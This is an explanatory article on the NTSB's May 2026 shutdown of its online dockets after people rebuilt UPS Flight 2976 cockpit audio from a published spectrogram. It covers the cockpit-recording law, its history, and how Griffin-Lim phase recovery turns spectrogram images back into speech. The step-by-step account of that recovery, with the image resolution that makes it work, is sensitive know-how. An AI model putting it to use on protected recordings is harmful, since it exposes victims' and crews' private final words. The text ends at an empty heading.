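# The NTSB's 2026 docket shutdown and file review after cockpit audio from UPS Flight 2976 was rebuilt from an image

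## What an accident docket holds and what the law keeps out of it

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. For each investigation it publishes a docket, a file of the evidence it has gathered, and since June 2009 it has posted new dockets online. In May 2026 it took the whole online collection down. Members of the public had found an image of sound in the docket on the crash of a cargo plane, UPS Flight 2976, and had used it to compute an approximate version of the cockpit audio. Federal law forbids the agency to release cockpit recordings because of what the agency, in its website notice *Docket Status*, calls the "highly sensitive nature" of cockpit speech.

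Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other modes of transport. An investigation ends with an official determination of probable cause and, where the Board sees a need, recommendations to prevent similar accidents. The Board's role does not include assigning blame. In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, the agency's chair, Homendy (2026), said she would not permit questions about fault, legal liability or outside litigation.

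An accident docket holds factual reports and the evidence investigators consider in determining a probable cause, according to the NTSB's search page. The docket on Atlas Air Flight 3591, a Boeing 767 freighter that crashed near Houston in 2019, included interview transcripts and photographs. When the NTSB opened that docket, it warned that the material contained no analysis, findings or probable cause, and that readers should draw no conclusions from it about how or why the aircraft crashed. The analysis, findings and probable cause come later, in the final report. The public therefore sees the evidence while investigators are still deciding what it means, and the agency may add material after the docket opens.

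The NTSB kept paper dockets long before it had a website. According to AviationPros' *NTSB to Release All Accident Investigation Public Dockets to its Web Site*, the agency planned to begin posting every public docket online on 1 June 2009, partly to improve how it handled freedom of information requests. It did not automatically post older dockets, and the NTSB's *Aviation Information Resources* tells readers who cannot find one online to request it by web form or telephone. In a 2024 law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Disclosure, Availability, and Use of Information*, Congress gave the NTSB 24 months to put all records in its public dockets into an online database, regardless of their age. That deadline passed on 16 May 2026, three days before the UPS docket opened.

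Anyone can search the dockets by accident number, place, date or mode of transport, and people outside the aviation industry read them too. Lawyers use them because a party to a lawsuit can normally get only the published part of a cockpit transcript. *Charlie Victor Romeo*, a stage play and later a film, used transcripts to re-create the last minutes of six flights. Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot who sat on the Board from 2006 to 2021 and chaired it from 2017, recalls in an article for Informa Markets that the final seconds of the Eastern 212 transcript stayed with him. The crew chatted about cars and the Arab oil embargo during a foggy approach to Charlotte, then crashed in a cornfield three miles short of the runway, killing 72 people.

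### The crash of UPS Flight 2976 and the hearing

On 4 November 2025 a Boeing MD-11F freighter operated by United Parcel Service lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed shortly afterwards. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground, and injured another 23 people on the ground. Early reports give 14 deaths because one of the injured died 51 days after the accident. Some sources still use the older figure, including the NTSB's web page for the hearing, *Investigative Hearing* (2026), which lists 11 deaths on the ground.

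The NTSB holds hearings for only some accidents, taking sworn testimony on issues that investigators have chosen in advance. The UPS hearing took place on 19 and 20 May 2026 in the agency's boardroom in Washington, with a public livestream. The first day covered how operators report anomalies found in maintenance, how Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) follow up safety problems in aircraft already in service, and how they tell operators what they have decided. On the second day, witnesses answered questions about the pylon, the structure that attaches an engine to the wing. The questions covered the certification rules for a pylon that separates and the design of the aircraft systems that run through and near its attachment points.

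The NTSB chooses parties for their technical knowledge. The five that took part were Boeing, the FAA, the airline division of the Teamsters union, the maintenance company ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, and UPS. Each witness took questions first from an NTSB technical panel, then from the parties in short timed rounds, and then from the Board members.

Homendy told the room that the docket had opened to the public that morning. It was six and a half months after the crash, and the final report was not yet out. The exhibits included a spectrogram, an image of sound, which people soon used to rebuild the cockpit audio.

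### The cockpit voice recorder and the people who may hear it

Large commercial aircraft carry two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading, and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores sound. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, the CVR has four channels, and one of its microphones is usually on the overhead panel between the two pilots. The CVR records the pilots' conversations with each other, the cabin crew and air traffic control, along with other sounds such as engine noise, stall warnings, landing gear movement, and clicks and pops. Investigators use these background sounds to work out engine speed, system failures and the timing of events. Older CVRs keep the last 30 minutes of sound, and solid-state digital ones keep the last two hours.

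The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) sets out the rules its staff must follow when handling this material. Nobody may play the recorder at the crash site or at the airline's premises. It goes to the laboratory in Washington, where a specialist copies the full recording. Only four people may listen without asking permission: that specialist, the investigator in charge of the case, and the directors of the Office of Aviation Safety and the Office of Research and Engineering. Other staff must explain why they need access and sign a log each time they listen. Staff may not play a recording over the telephone or send its contents by email.

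A group chaired by the NTSB specialist then writes the transcript. The specialist must invite the FAA, and the airframe manufacturer, the operator and the pilots' union usually send one person each. At least one member should be a pilot qualified on the aircraft type, and some members typically know the crew's voices. Pilots who survived the accident may not join, though the agency lets them hear the recording afterwards as a courtesy. All members sign a nondisclosure agreement. During the session, they may use a mobile device to look up manuals and charts but not to text or call. The specialist collects and destroys any notes.

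Sumwalt describes how the group works in Informa Markets. Members sit in one of three soundproof rooms, wearing headphones, and listen to the whole recording once without stopping. The group's chairman then plays it phrase by phrase, sometimes word by word, and types what the members agree they heard, which they can see on screens. Members take any notes on blue paper, which the NTSB hands out and counts back in at the end of the day. Sumwalt needed an escort to enter the recorder laboratory even when he was chairman of the Board and had a top-secret clearance.

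The group records what it hears without interpreting it. Members describe a noise they can identify as a "sound similar to" its likely source. They transcribe all the conversation in their assigned portion because the two office directors decide later what is relevant. The directors may cut remarks unrelated to the accident if the transcript marks the cut. In the published version, # stands for an expletive and @ for a person's name. Sumwalt appears as "Robert @" in the transcript from USAir 405, whose crew discussed one of his articles minutes before they crashed. Until publication day, the docket system holds only a placeholder for the report on the recorder.

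These safeguards are meant to prevent leaks by people who have heard the recording or read the draft. Sumwalt reasons that any leak must have come from someone on the short list of listeners. In the UPS case, nobody who rebuilt the audio had been near the laboratory.

### What 49 U.S.C. 1114(c) forbids and requires

Section 1114(a) of title 49 of the US Code generally requires the NTSB to give the public a copy of any record it receives, on request and at reasonable cost. Subsection (c) makes an exception for cockpit recordings and is the legal basis for their secrecy. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* sets out this exception in three paragraphs.

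Paragraph (1) bars the Board from publicly disclosing "any part of a cockpit voice or video recorder recording" or any transcript of what flight crew and ground stations say to one another. The ban has no time limit, so it still applies after an investigation ends. The NTSB treats it as absolute when people request tapes under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to federal records. Its guidance for requesters, *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*, lists cockpit voice recorder tapes among the things that another statute prevents it from releasing. In 1993, a federal court in Colorado upheld the agency's refusal of a request for the recording from United Airlines Flight 585.

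Under an exception in paragraph (2), the Board "shall make public" any part of a transcript that it decides is relevant to the accident. It must do so at the time of the public hearing or, if there is no hearing, when a majority of the other factual reports go into the docket. The NTSB could therefore decide which parts of the Flight 2976 transcript were relevant, but it could not hold those parts back until its final report.

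Under paragraph (3), the Board may refer to cockpit recordings at any time when making safety recommendations. If a recording reveals a danger to aircraft still flying, the Board does not have to wait for a hearing before making a recommendation.

Congress last changed the subsection in October 2018. Until then, the duty to publish covered transcripts and written descriptions of what a cockpit video showed. The amendment extended it to still images from a video recorder, if the Board finds them relevant. It also added subsection (g), which requires the Board to protect any information that readily identifies a person, living or dead, before publishing an image. Several online copies of the law still have the older wording, in which the ban and the duty to publish are both in paragraph (1) and the sentence on safety recommendations is paragraph (2). The agency's guidance on information requests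 cites paragraph (1) as its authority for releasing transcripts, which fits only the old numbering. A copy updated in April 2026 by PolicyRisk, a website that republishes federal law, matches the 2018 text.

The "still image" in the 2018 amendment is a frame from a camera. The subsection does not mention images made from sound recordings, such as spectrograms. This omission allowed the later dispute over whether publishing a spectrogram breaks the ban.

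### Delta Flight 1141 and the history of the ban

The ban is six years older than the 1988 crash that journalists and former officials often cite as its origin. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, an NPR report from May 2026, traces the ban to that crash, and so does Sumwalt.

When the government proposed requiring cockpit voice recorders on airliners in 1963, the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, feared that employers and regulators would use the recordings against crews. It asked for a rule limiting their use to accident investigation. According to an NTSB official (Julius (2004), in *Written Statement of Christopher Julius*), the government replied that accident investigation was the only purpose, but that an aviation regulator could not bind the courts. The NTSB made its own rule against releasing tapes in 1968. That rule depended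 on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which Congress narrowed in 1976, leaving the agency without clear authority to refuse a request.

*Public Law 97-309* (1982), which mainly extended an aviation insurance programme, included a section requiring the NTSB to withhold cockpit recordings and transcripts. The exception was relevant portions of a transcript, which the NTSB had to release at its public hearing and no later than 60 days after the accident. Pilots had been pressing for later release. In April 1982, The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (3)* described their anger that the transcript from the Air Florida crash in Washington came out weeks before the hearing. A union spokesman complained that people who read a transcript on its own start "trying to read tea leaves with it".

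The law was already in force in August 1988, when Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth, killing 14 people. The pilots had not set the wing flaps and slats that the aircraft needed to climb. All three cockpit crew members survived, and Delta later dismissed them. The NTSB published a transcript with part of the conversation removed as irrelevant. The missing part came out about a year after the crash. Deseret News reported on 2 August 1989 that it was 10 minutes out of 30. While the aircraft waited to take off, the crew and a flight attendant, who died in the crash, had joked about putting the flight attendants' dating habits on the recorder so that the media would have "a juicy tidbit" if they crashed. Someone added that they ought to leave something for their wives and children to listen to. Television stations broadcast the tape.

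Accounts differ on how the recording became public. Sumwalt writes that a Dallas television station fought for a year to get it under the Freedom of Information Act, and that a judge then ordered the NTSB to release it. Julius states that a Texas state court instead ordered Delta to release it, after the NTSB had returned the original to the airline, and that the agency has never authorised the release of any cockpit recording. Julius's version is more likely because it is the agency's own account of its legal history and fits the law at the time. The 1982 act applied to the Board, not to an airline that had its tape back.

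The U.S. Congress' *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990* (1990) repeated the ban on the NTSB releasing cockpit recordings in almost the same words, and dropped the 60-day limit so that transcripts would appear alongside the rest of the evidence. Under a new provision, a party to a lawsuit could obtain a cockpit recording only if a judge reviewed it in private and found that the published transcript was not enough for a fair trial and that the recording was necessary for one. The judge then had to confine the recording to the case and seal it if it became evidence. These limits remain in section 1154 of the same title, *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*. On signing the act, President Bush (1990) wrote that the recordings needed protection from "sensationalism and unwarranted disclosure", but that litigants should get prompt and complete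 access through the courts.

*Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004), an article in the union's magazine, Air Line Pilot, reports that the union had sought a stricter law, one that would bar litigants from using the recordings at all and stop anyone from using them against the pilots involved. Concerns about the constitutional right to a fair trial, and ordinary politics, prevented this. An American statute could also do little about accidents abroad. In January 2000 NBC's *Dateline* broadcast the voices of the pilots of American Airlines Flight 965, which had crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The Colombian authorities had run that investigation, and the NTSB never learned who had supplied the tape. Later in 2000 Congress extended the ban to cockpit video and added a parallel rule for recorders in trains, road vehicles and ships.

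### The case for keeping the audio private

Pilots give privacy as their first reason. Few other people work under a microphone that stores everything they say, and the union has held since 1963 that crews should accept it only for accident investigation. Recorders are also easy to defeat. Sumwalt flew with a captain who would push a rubber crutch tip over the cockpit microphone, presumably so that nobody could learn what the crew had said before a crash. If more pilots expected their recordings to air on the evening news, more of them might do the same or talk less, and investigators would lose evidence. One captain does not establish that prediction, but if it were wrongly dismissed, future investigations would suffer.

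The other concern is the families of the dead. Homendy wrote on X in May 2026 that the laws exist to protect privacy and the integrity of investigations, and out of respect for victims and their families. Sumwalt, who has listened to scores of these recordings, says he finds nothing entertaining in them and cannot understand the appeal of a play based on the transcripts.

Flight 1141 is a difficult case for this position. The NTSB had cut the cockpit banter from the transcript as irrelevant, yet it concluded in its final report that lengthy conversation unrelated to the flight had reduced the crew's vigilance in preparing the aircraft for takeoff. The public heard the full exchange only because the tape got out. Still, a fuller transcript would have given readers the same information, and the Board already has the power to publish one. The episode is a better argument for having the directors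 cut less from transcripts than for releasing audio.

A transcript cannot convey tone, which can affect how the public judges a crew. Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes YouTube videos, was the first to point out publicly that the audio might be recoverable from the UPS image. He told NPR that he understands why the NTSB withholds the last moments before a crash. He had read the UPS transcript before he heard the rebuilt audio, and the pilots sounded much calmer and more professional than he had expected from the text.

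## How pictures of cockpit sound entered the files and how speech was recovered from one

A cockpit recording often contains sounds that nobody in the listening room can identify by ear. The NTSB can order a sound spectrum study of these sounds, in which a recorder specialist measures the frequencies in the recording and the strength of each. The specialist can display the result as a spectrogram, an image with time along the bottom, frequency up the side, and loudness shown by colour or brightness.

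### Sound spectrum studies in the CVR handbook

Rotating machinery suits this kind of analysis because its pitch depends on its speed. For example, a fan with 30 blades turning 50 times a second produces 1,500 pulses of air a second, which appear on a spectrogram as a steady line at 1,500 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). An investigator can calculate the fan's speed from that line. According to the NTSB's 2019 CVR handbook, a study can, under ideal conditions, establish engine speed, the noise of meshing gears and the aircraft's speed over the ground, among other things.

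After consulting the chief of the Vehicle Recorder Division, the investigator in charge decides whether to order a study. The chief then assigns a specialist, who often works alone. The study is separate from the work of the group that writes the transcript, and a different specialist may do it. If the study needs more expertise, parties such as the manufacturer or the airline may send someone if the two office directors who control access to the recording approve. If the parties decline, the NTSB still issues a report.

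The handbook has a full section on publishing the transcript, but none of its 19 numbered sections includes a rule for publishing a sound spectrum study or an instruction to check whether a spectrogram shows speech. Federal nondisclosure law does apply to anyone at the agency who learns what is on a recording, however they learn it, so a specialist who realized that an image could reveal speech would have had grounds to withhold it.

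The 2001 edition of the NTSB's handbook had no section on these studies. It mentioned them once, to warn foreign governments not to assume that a transcript included one. By 2019 the agency had written down who orders a study and who carries it out, but not how to publish one. Since the rules on the recording itself are so strict, the most likely explanation for the gap is that the agency thought of a spectrogram as a measurement rather than a copy of the recording.

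### The Flight 587 study of 2002

The NTSB was putting spectrograms of cockpit sound into public dockets more than 20 years before the UPS crash. American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, crashed at Belle Harbor, New York, on 12 November 2001 after its vertical tail came off. The NTSB's *Group Chairman's Sound Spectrum Study* (2002) is a 15-page exhibit from that investigation, dated 12 September 2002. An NTSB engineer led the group, which included members from Airbus, the French accident investigation bureau, American Airlines and its pilots' union.

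The group wanted to know whether the airframe had been vibrating abnormally before the tail failed. A large airliner naturally vibrates at about 5 to 15 Hz, below the onboard tape recorder's design range of 200 Hz to a little over 5,000 Hz, so the group looked for the vibration indirectly. Air rushing past the cockpit makes a steady hiss, and a shaking airframe makes the hiss swell and fade in time with the shaking. The group tracked the loudness of the hiss above about 2,000 Hz, to avoid voices and other cockpit sounds, and measured a vibration of 6 to 12 Hz that stayed fairly constant until the end of the recording.

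For a second method, the group filtered out everything above 100 Hz and made seven spectrograms of what remained, showing weak sounds in blue-green and strong ones in red and yellow. The spectrograms showed little energy below about 30 Hz, and loud noises made the method unusable for the last part of the recording. Neither method revealed any unusual vibration before the sounds that preceded the loss of control.

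Those seven images contain almost no speech. Most of the sound that distinguishes words lies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, the range that telephones traditionally carried, and the filter had removed all of it. The exhibit also contains eight waveform charts, which plot the strength of the signal over the final few minutes of the flight, with remarks from the transcript printed underneath. A plot needs more than 6,000 points per second to trace a 3,000 Hz vibration, far more than fit across a page covering many seconds. The charts therefore show little more than when somebody spoke and how loudly.

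The 2002 exhibit is good evidence that publishing such studies was an established practice, but not that the studies had always exposed speech. That depended on which sounds were being studied. A study of low-frequency vibration could leave out voices, while a study of an alarm or a whistle might need the same frequencies as speech. A spectrogram made to study voices would have to show speech. *Speech Analysis in Accident Investigation* (Brenner, 2010) describes the NTSB's use of speech analysis, with help from outside scientists, to gather evidence about people involved in accidents.

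### The ringing sound on UPS Flight 2976

Investigators listening to the UPS recording heard a high-pitched ringing that began just after the pilots raised the aircraft's nose to leave the runway. According to a passage of the NTSB's study quoted on the technology forum Hacker News, the ringing started at 17:13:05.5 Eastern time, at about 6.35 kilohertz, and continued at varying strength until the recording ended. A second tone, at about 2.1 kilohertz, accompanied it. The NTSB could not identify either tone.

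Engineers recorded various cockpit sounds on another MD-11 and compared their spectrograms with those from the accident flight to look for a match, according to Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF*. Investigators still had not found the source of the ringing when Michigan Public carried its report at the end of May 2026.

The NTSB published the analysis as a PDF among thousands of pages of other exhibits. *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, by Skores for CNN, reported that the audio people rebuilt from it covered the last 30 seconds of the flight and the test sounds from the other aircraft. The UPS file differed here from the spectrograms of Flight 587. Its plot showed tones at both 2.1 and 6.35 kilohertz, so it must have covered a good part of the speech range. The pilots were talking throughout the emergency, so their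 voices were in the same stretch of sound as the tones that interested the investigators.

### What a spectrogram keeps and what it drops

Digital audio is a long list of numbers, each a reading of air pressure at one instant. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the list into short overlapping pieces called frames, typically a few hundredths of a second long, and fades each one in and out with a weighting curve called a window. It then calculates how much of each frequency the frame contains. This calculation is the short-time Fourier transform, usually abbreviated to STFT. A University of Illinois lecture gives it in the following form, with minor changes of notation:

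X(t, k) = Σₙ x(n) · w(n − tD) · e^(−jωₖ(n − tD))

Here x(n) is the sound at sample n, w is the window, t is the frame number, D is the number of samples between the starts of consecutive frames, and ωₖ is the frequency being tested. The sum runs over all samples.

Each result X(t, k) is a complex number, a + jb. Its magnitude, √(a² + b²), is the strength of that frequency in that frame. Its phase is the point the wave has reached in its cycle, such as a crest or a trough. Anyone who has both can reverse the transform and add the overlapping frames together to get the original sound back.

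A spectrogram shows only the magnitude of the Fourier transform X, usually in decibels as 20 log₁₀|X|, and omits the phase. The full transform is trivial to reverse, but the picture lacks the phase needed to do that. One Hacker News commenter called a spectrogram "literally the same audio" and described the transform as trivial to reverse, but added that the phase was missing.

The loss of phase matters because the frames have to fit together. Suppose two neighbouring frames both contain a 500 Hz tone at the same strength. The tone runs smoothly from one frame to the next only if the phases make the crests line up. Otherwise, a crest in one frame may meet a trough in the other, and the two partly cancel. A recording with random phases throughout would have about the right pitches at about the right times, but it would sound rough and watery.

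The magnitude of a single point in a spectrogram isn't enough to determine its phase. A magnitude of 5 could come from 3 + 4j, 4 + 3j, or infinitely many other complex numbers. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a chapter in an online speech processing textbook, explains why the magnitudes of a whole spectrogram narrow down the possible phases. Neighbouring frames overlap, so they partly describe the same sound, and the window spreads each tone across several neighbouring frequencies. The magnitudes are therefore related, and most choices of phase would contradict those relations.

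### The Griffin-Lim method

In 1984, Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published a method that exploits this redundancy. *unlocbox note 007* describes it as a version of an older technique that Gerchberg and Saxton suggested for recovering lost phase. Griffin and Lim's method alternates between enforcing two requirements: the sound must have the magnitudes in the picture, and the frames must all come from one real sound.

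1. Take the magnitudes from the spectrogram and give every point a random phase.
2. Reverse the transform to produce a sound. It will be poor, because the frames disagree where they overlap, and adding them together averages out the disagreement.
3. Apply the STFT to that sound. The new frames are consistent with each other, since they come from a single sound, but their magnitudes no longer match the picture.
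4. Keep the new phases, put the original magnitudes back, and return to step 2.

Each round passes information between overlapping frames and neighbouring frequencies. A set of values is called consistent if steps 2 and 3 leave it unchanged, and the method moves towards a consistent set with the right magnitudes. *unlocbox note 007* measures the remaining error as the distance between the magnitudes of the rebuilt sound and those of the target, divided by the size of the target. An error of zero would mean the rebuilt sound produces exactly the same spectrogram as the original.

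In practice the method usually stops short of zero. It can settle at a local minimum, where no small change improves the match even though a better answer exists. The Aalto textbook shows this with two pure tones, where the method recovers the higher one decently but gets stuck on the lower one. The textbook then runs 32 rounds on a few seconds of real speech, using 30-millisecond frames that overlap by half. The distortion is easy to hear, but the overall quality is good.

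That test used exact magnitudes from the original audio. A picture in a PDF is a worse starting point because somebody has chosen a colour scale, fitted the plot to a page and perhaps added grid lines and labels. The numbers read back from it are no longer the exact spectrogram of any sound. The Illinois lecture lists this as the second problem in reversing a spectrogram, after the missing phase. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) warns that for some inputs, such as artificially created spectrograms, the method may never produce high-quality audio, however many rounds it runs. However, listeners to the UPS clips needed only intelligible speech, which is a lower standard.

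Another weakness is that Griffin-Lim treats all sounds alike. *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019) attributes the method's low quality partly to this, and notes that prior knowledge of the target signal can improve the result. Researchers have since combined Griffin-Lim with neural networks trained on speech. In *GLA-Grad++* (2025), for example, it guides a model that synthesises voices. Such networks can produce cleaner sound, but because they have learned what speech usually sounds like, they may fill a gap with a plausible sound that the pilot never made, which is a problem for accident evidence. Griffin-Lim by itself uses no knowledge of speech, so its errors tend to sound like noise.

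### What makes an image recoverable

The first factor is time resolution, or how much time each column of pixels covers. Suppose a plot spreads 30 seconds of sound across 3,000 pixels (these figures are illustrative and do not describe the UPS image). Each column then covers 10 milliseconds. Many consonants involve changes over a few tens of milliseconds, so each change would span several columns. If the same 30 seconds occupy only 300 pixels, each column covers 100 milliseconds, about the length of a speech sound or longer. A whole consonant and part of the vowel beside it can then merge into one column. For comparison, the frames in Aalto's speech test began 15 milliseconds apart.

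Suppose the plot is 800 pixels high and runs from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The larger image then holds 2.4 million magnitudes. Thirty seconds of audio covering that range needs 16,000 samples a second, or 480,000 in all, so the image supplies five known values for each unknown sample. This surplus allows a computer to estimate the phase, provided that the extra pixels contain real measurements and are not just an enlargement of a smaller plot. The 300-pixel image holds only 240,000 magnitudes, one for every two samples, so no method could recover the full recording from it without outside knowledge of what speech sounds like.

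To recover speech, the plot must cover the speech range, which the filtered images from Flight 587 did not, and it must separate neighbouring frequencies well enough. At 10 Hz a pixel, a plot can show the individual overtones of a voice, which for a deep male voice lie about 100 Hz apart. At 100 Hz a pixel the overtones merge, but the broad bands of energy that distinguish one vowel from another survive, so a listener might still follow the words while losing the pitch and character of the voice. However many pixels the plot has, a frame of 30 milliseconds cannot clearly separate tones less than roughly 33 Hz apart. Longer frames separate tones better but blur their timing. The specialist who makes the study chooses the frame length, and a long frame is a natural choice for a steady ringing tone.

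The loudness scale determines how accurately someone can turn colours back into numbers. A scale that covers 80 decibels in 256 shades has steps of about a third of a decibel, too small to matter. With 16 shades, the steps are 5 decibels and the result is much rougher. Any sound quieter than the bottom of the scale takes the background colour and is lost. In a cockpit full of alarms and wind, a scale chosen to bring out the loudest noises might hide a quiet voice. A printed colour key shows how loud a sound each colour represents, which helps both scientists reading the picture and anyone trying to turn it back into sound.

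JPEG compression can do further damage because it discards fine detail, especially in colour, so the faint stripes of a voice may blur together. Lossless formats keep every pixel. A PDF can also store an image at a far higher resolution than the screen shows at normal size. A plot that looks like a small coloured smudge may be several thousand pixels wide in the file, and an official checking it by eye would have no reason to suspect this.

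### From Manley's post to the clips

Scott Manley, the YouTuber who first pointed out the problem, posted about the image on 20 May 2026, the day after the docket opened. He doubted that the agency should have published the spectrogram, because the image held megabytes of data and "you can probably reconstruct a lot of audio" from that much. The size of the file suggested a detailed image. Manley has since deleted the post, but *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation* (Claburn, 2026), an article in The Register, quotes it.

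Some of his followers treated it as a challenge. John McElhone, who runs a small company making electrical turbines and often uses AI tools to write code, told Michigan Public that he knew nothing about audio but still turned the spectrograms back into sound in about ten minutes. He did not put the result online, but other people posted theirs on X, Reddit and elsewhere. The NTSB took its docket system offline in response and asked the platforms to remove the posts.

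Skores reported that the clips had background noise and echoes. Some of this would have been in the cockpit, where alarms were sounding, but echoes also occur when the estimated phases do not quite fit from one frame to the next. The NTSB had published the transcript in the same docket, and people make out distorted speech far more easily when they know the words. The clips may therefore have sounded clearer to listeners who had just read the transcript than to those who had not.

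The transcript is also the public's only way to check the clips, because few people have access to the recording itself. Anyone posting a clip could have cleaned it up, edited it or run it through a speech model without saying so. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the posts "manipulated". That is accurate in the sense that every clip was a computed estimate, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that the voices were invented.

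Some coverage gave the impression that the audio was an AI voice reading the transcript. Godlewski's article in the magazine FLYING correctly said that the audio came from sound spectrum imagery, but it was headlined *NTSB: UPS Cockpit Voice Recordings Fabricated With AI*, and a photo caption referred to people using AI "to animate the crash transcripts". A voice generator reading a transcript would have produced the right words with made-up timing, tone and stress. The rebuilt audio took its timing, tone and stress from the pilots' own speech, as recorded in the picture, which is why it affected the privacy that the law protects.

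### How much of this was due to AI

The NTSB attributed the episode to "advances in image recognition and computational methods" in its public notice, and Homendy wrote of "emerging technology". A spokesperson told CNN that the agency had been publishing this kind of material for years and that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture".

That statement is wrong about the world at large, though it may well be accurate about the NTSB's own staff. Claburn pointed out that the technique described as "emerging" was at least 42 years old, and Jalopnik made the same objection. Software was also easy to find. librosa, a free programming library for audio, includes Griffin-Lim as a ready-made function that runs 32 rounds by default. Replying to the announcement that the NTSB (2026) posted on X on 21 May, one user recalled watching an intern at a US naval laboratory in about 1990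 decode a voice from a waveform printed on a business card. The anecdote is unverified and concerns a different kind of picture, but nothing in it is implausible.

McElhone described AI's role as limited. He said that the AI was "just using tools that already exist", and that somebody could write the same code by hand, though it would take "much, much longer". By his account, the AI wrote a program that did ordinary signal processing. A Hacker News reader, citing a news article, said that the person who made one version had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The reader guessed that the image must have lacked the resolution to work without it, but this confuses writing a program with adding missing detail to an image. Another reader agreed more closely with McElhone, writing that AI "just made data preparation and coding a bit less work".

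"A bit less" is probably an understatement. Before coding assistants, a person who wanted to do this needed to know that spectrograms can be reversed, what the method is called, that a software library implements it, and how to convert coloured pixels into a grid of magnitudes with the correct time and frequency scales. An audio engineer would have known most of this and could perhaps have finished in an afternoon. A turbine maker with no background in audio would have had to learn it first, and most such people would not have bothered. The AI supplied the knowledge along with the code. McElhone's ten-minute figure is his recollection of one attempt, and there is no timed attempt by hand to compare it with, but it suggests a large effect.

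The speech was recoverable with a method from 1984, though AI explains much of why ordinary members of the public recovered it within two days of publication. Because the method is that old, any sufficiently detailed spectrogram of cockpit speech that the NTSB had put online could have been turned back into sound from the day it appeared by anyone with the right training. If the recovery had depended on a recent advance in AI, the agency could reasonably have regarded its earlier spectrograms as safe when it published them.

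Manley's post gave people the reason to recover the audio. When the NTSB announced that it had taken the dockets offline, he publicly thanked it for looking into the matter. By the end of the month he regretted how he had raised it. He told Michigan Public that the NTSB should not have published the images, but that his own mistake had been to "idly speculate in public" about something with possible legal consequences. He said he should have worked on it further himself or simply told the agency. Computer security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the system's owner, who then has time to fix it before they publish. A private message would have given the NTSB a chance to withdraw one PDF before thousands of people learned what was in it, although the file had already been public for a day and anyone might have downloaded it.

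## The shutdown of the docket system, 20 to 22 May 2026

On the afternoon of Thursday 21 May 2026, the NTSB announced that its docket system was unavailable. It had closed all its online dockets less than a day after Scott Manley suggested on X that the UPS image might reveal cockpit audio. Late on Friday afternoon, it announced that the system was open again.

### From Manley's post to the reopening

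A copy of the NTSB's shutdown announcement on X is timestamped 7:07 pm UTC on 21 May, which was 3:07 pm in Washington. The times of Manley's post and the reopening announcement are calculated from the 64-bit number that X gives every post. In that number, 41 bits count the milliseconds since a fixed starting date, and the last 22 identify the machine that issued the number and its place in the queue. Dividing the number by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives the count of milliseconds. The difference between two posts' counts is the time between them. This works even for Manley's deleted post, because links to it still contain the number.

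By this count, Manley posted about 19 hours 50 minutes before the shutdown announcement, and the reopening announcement came about 26 hours 45 minutes after it.

| Eastern time | UTC | Event | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May, morning | 19 May | The NTSB opens the UPS docket | Homendy's remarks at the hearing |
| 20 May, about 7:17 pm | 20 May, about 23:17 | Manley posts about the image | Calculation from post numbers |
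| 21 May, 3:07 pm | 21 May, 19:07 | The NTSB announces the shutdown | Timestamp on the post |
| 21 May, about 5 pm | 21 May, about 21:00 | Manley thanks the agency on X | Estimate from the post ages shown on X |
| 22 May, about 5:52 pm | 22 May, about 21:52 | The NTSB announces the reopening | Calculation from post numbers |

There is no reliable time for the first clip. MiGFlug's blog article *Spectrogram Leak Cracks Open the Black Box* (2026) says that Manley posted on the day the docket opened, that strangers rebuilt the audio within minutes, and that the clips were on X and Reddit "by the next morning". Its date for Manley's post is wrong by a day, but its timing for the clips could be right if "the next morning" means 21 May, the morning after he posted. Jalopnik leaves open whether the people who rebuilt the audio got the idea from Manley or had it independently, so a clip could have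 appeared earlier. The only certainty is that rebuilt audio existed by 3:07 pm on 21 May, because the announcement refers to it.

The agency reacted fairly quickly. Manley posted on the evening of the hearing's second day, and most of the next 19 hours 50 minutes fell outside office hours. The NTSB has not said when it first learned of the problem or when it switched the system off. The system was already down when the agency announced the shutdown, and it may have come back before Friday's announcement, so the 26 hours 45 minutes between the two announcements only approximates the length of the outage.

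### What the agency closed

The shutdown covered the dockets of thousands of investigations, according to Michigan Public. The NTSB put up a notice in their place with the same text as its post on X. The notice gave the cause of the shutdown, stated that federal law prohibits the release of cockpit audio, and described the docket system as "temporarily unavailable". It did not give a reopening date or another way to request a file. WDRB (2026), a Louisville television station, described the closure as a restriction on part of the agency's website and reported that the NTSB had not said when full access would return.

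The UPS docket had been open for a little over two days. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* that, during the hearing, investigators described surveillance video of the left engine and pylon separating, and witnesses answered questions about earlier findings on the bearings. After the shutdown, reporters and engineers could no longer check that testimony against the exhibits unless they had saved copies. People reading dockets on other accidents, such as a train derailment or a light aircraft accident from ten years earlier, also lost access to any files they had not saved.

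Michigan Public called the closure "unprecedented". Matthew Keys used the same word in a reply to the NTSB on X and called the closure "an inappropriate move by a government agency, regardless of the reason".

### The agency's explanation

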